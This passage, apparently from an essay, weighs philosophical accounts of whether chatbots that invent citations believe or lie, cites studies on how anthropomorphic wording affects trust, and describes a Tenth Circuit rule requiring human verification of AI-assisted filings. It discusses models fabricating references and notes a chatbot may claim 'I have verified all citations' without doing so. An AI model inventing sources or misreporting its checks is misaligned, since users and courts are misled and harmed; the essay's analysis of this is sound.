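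Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on subjects where its answers vary. People can test this for references by asking a model the same question repeatedly. GPT-4 had no stable quasi-belief about who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", because its answers varied, but it makes sense to say that it quasi-believed Hillier and Lieberman had written the invented textbook. Repeating the question casts doubt on the first title, but people would need to check a library catalogue to discover that the second was invented.

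Congdon's point about villains still limits what one can infer from a test. A quasi-belief that appears in one kind of conversation may be missing in another, so a model tested in a chat window may answer differently in a company's research tool with a different system prompt.

Chalmers also argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. If so, a user who writes "you promised me last week" is normally addressing a new quasi-agent with the same parameters.

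### The case for a full mind

Cappelen and Dever want to drop the prefix and the caveats. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which can know, believe and want things, make plans and carry them out. They leave consciousness aside altogether. Their argument has a simple form:

1. Observation shows that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
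2. Such abilities come with others. Whoever reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and whoever knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
3. ChatGPT therefore has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They think it is reasonable to infer an intention from an action unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, but they don't claim that these connections hold by definition.

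Cappelen and Dever argue that invented references don't show that a model has no mind, though they may seem to. People also make things up, hold contradictory beliefs and give answers that have nothing to do with the question. Eight-year-olds do it constantly, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call the mistake of inferring a missing mind from poor performance the performance–existence fallacy.

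An invented paper on moss has the right form and the right subject, which is why it fools people. It is closer to an ordinary mistake, like naming St. Louis as the capital of Missouri (it is Jefferson City), than to answering "grilled cheese sandwiches", which seems to show that the speaker hasn't understood the question. A critic might still object to how bizarre the model's errors can be. Cappelen and Dever accept that some errors are too bizarre to tolerate, but point out that people also make bizarre errors when they are ill, drugged or distracted.

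The first step of the argument is easier to attack. Cappelen and Dever observe, for example, that if ChatGPT attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges its mistake and updates its answer. But a program that gave in to every objection would do the same, so we would also have to check whether ChatGPT stands by a correct attribution when a user disputes it.

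There is also a general reason to distrust such observations. *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that, for most of history, open-ended and meaningful language came almost only from people, so people plausibly assume a mind behind any fluent reply. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, but it also agrees with Cappelen and Dever that philosophers built such assumptions into their theories of language. Cappelen and Dever can reply that people know other people's minds by the same kind of observation, without inspecting anyone's brain. That is true, but people share a biology and an upbringing with the people they observe, which they don't share with a chatbot.

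Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's output has no literal meaning, because words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and a model can't plausibly have those intentions. Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction, from "it answers questions" to "it has intentions". Both sides broadly agree that language and intention go together, but they differ on whether they are more certain that the model uses language or that it lacks intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so another experiment with citations is unlikely to settle them.

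Settling this dispute would be of limited help to the user with the invented moss paper, because it wouldn't show whether the other two papers exist. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the chatbot can't have lied, because it didn't assert anything. If Cappelen and Dever are right, it could have lied, but a full agent can also be mistaken or careless, so one would still need evidence that it knew better and meant to deceive.

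### Mistakes in both directions

A wrong description does harm when the user acts on it. A user who pictures the model as a conscientious assistant might add "do not invent sources" and paste the resulting list into a manuscript, because a careful person given that instruction would have checked the sources. Nobody has checked them, and some may still be invented.

Someone who has learned that a chatbot "only predicts words" will sensibly look the references up, but may also conclude that instructions are a waste of time. They then miss the large drop in invented references that a one-sentence instruction can bring. They also have no reason to ask the model whether a paper exists, although GPT-4's answers to that question did contain useful information. The forum reply that attributed the unrequested citations to the style of the text showed a better understanding of prediction, because it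 also suggested telling the AI not to produce them. An instruction changes the model's predictions because it is part of the context they are based on.

The chatbot's own wording also affects how much people trust it. Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested this in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) with 2,165 participants in the United States. The participants used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text, with or without a voice. When it had a voice, people found it more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised the accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. Neither the voice nor the word "I" made the answers any better. The study measured ratings, though, and people who rate an answer as accurate may still check it.

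Sunnie Kim and colleagues also measured behaviour in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Human-like wording can therefore make people more careful, though these participants still accepted some wrong answers.

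Different mental words may also affect trust differently. In an experiment with 410 participants, published in 2025, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked people which mental states they attributed to a language model, then let them revise their decisions after receiving its advice. People who considered the model more intelligent followed its advice more. People who thought it more conscious did not, and those who attributed more feelings and experiences to it tended to follow its advice less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that saying a chatbot "understands" a rule could encourage misplaced trust more than saying it has feelings.

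None of the three experiments tested whether people check references less often after telling a chatbot not to invent any. A study could test this by giving two groups the same list of references, telling only one group that the chatbot had received this instruction, and counting how many references each group looks up.

### Who has to answer for the citation

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for invented sources before philosophers have agreed on which words describe the model's behaviour. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, published a new rule on November 20, 2026. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the rule requires human review of all filings that use AI. Lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. According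 to the court's rules page, *FRAP and Local Rules*, changes to its local rules take effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, if someone violates the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal, impose fines, or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

The version the court proposed in September was more detailed. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Reuters, reports that a person would have had to confirm that the cited decisions exist, the quotations are correct, the legal analysis is sound, and the document meets procedural and ethical requirements. The proposal covered both whether a source exists and how it is used, whereas the source rule covers only whether it exists.

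All these duties fall on the person who files the document. This doesn't imply that the court thinks a language model can't understand a rule about citations. A senior lawyer who signs a brief has to answer for the work of the junior lawyer who drafted it, even though the junior understands what a citation is. The duty to check would remain even if models understood the rule perfectly, because people who understand a rule still make mistakes.

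The rule also does not imply that models understand. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that the reason for it is that people are not properly checking the AI-assisted documents they file, although lawyers already have to check the accuracy of their filings. Some lawyers think this existing duty makes a special rule unnecessary, and another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that the existing rules were sufficient. Singling out AI does imply that its output needs particular care, but that is a judgment about reliability, which a court could also make about a badly indexed database.

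If a chatbot writes "I have verified all citations", a lawyer can't submit that sentence as the certificate the rule requires, even if it is true, because a human has to do the verifying.

The court had taken the same approach in earlier cases. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one appeal, the judges couldn't find seven of the cases Amarsingh had cited and could think of no likely explanation other than generative AI. Judge Hartz wrote that there was "nothing inherently problematic" about using it in legal practice, but criticised its careless use. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the judges ordered Moore to supply accurate copies of eleven cases or explain how nonexistent ones had got into her brief. She also had to identify any AI tools she had used, along with her prompts and their outputs.

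Such prompts could show whether a litigant had told the chatbot to cite only real cases. If the litigant had, the records would be evidence of how well the model complied, and perhaps also that the litigant had taken some care. They wouldn't show that anyone had looked the cases up. Like the authors who paste in a chatbot's references without reading them, a litigant who relies on the instruction alone has skipped the checking that the court expects a person to do.

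The litigant's choice among the five descriptions doesn't matter for this purpose. "It lied to me" presents the litigant as a victim, and "it hallucinated" presents the invented case as a technical fault, but under the new rule both admit that nobody checked. Damien Charlotin, a consultant who tracks such incidents, found that court cases involving invented citations decreased worldwide in 2026. Henderson reports that Charlotin credits both greater awareness of the problem and better models. A count of court cases can't separate these two causes, because it excludes both the invented citations that lawyers catch before filing and those that models never produce.
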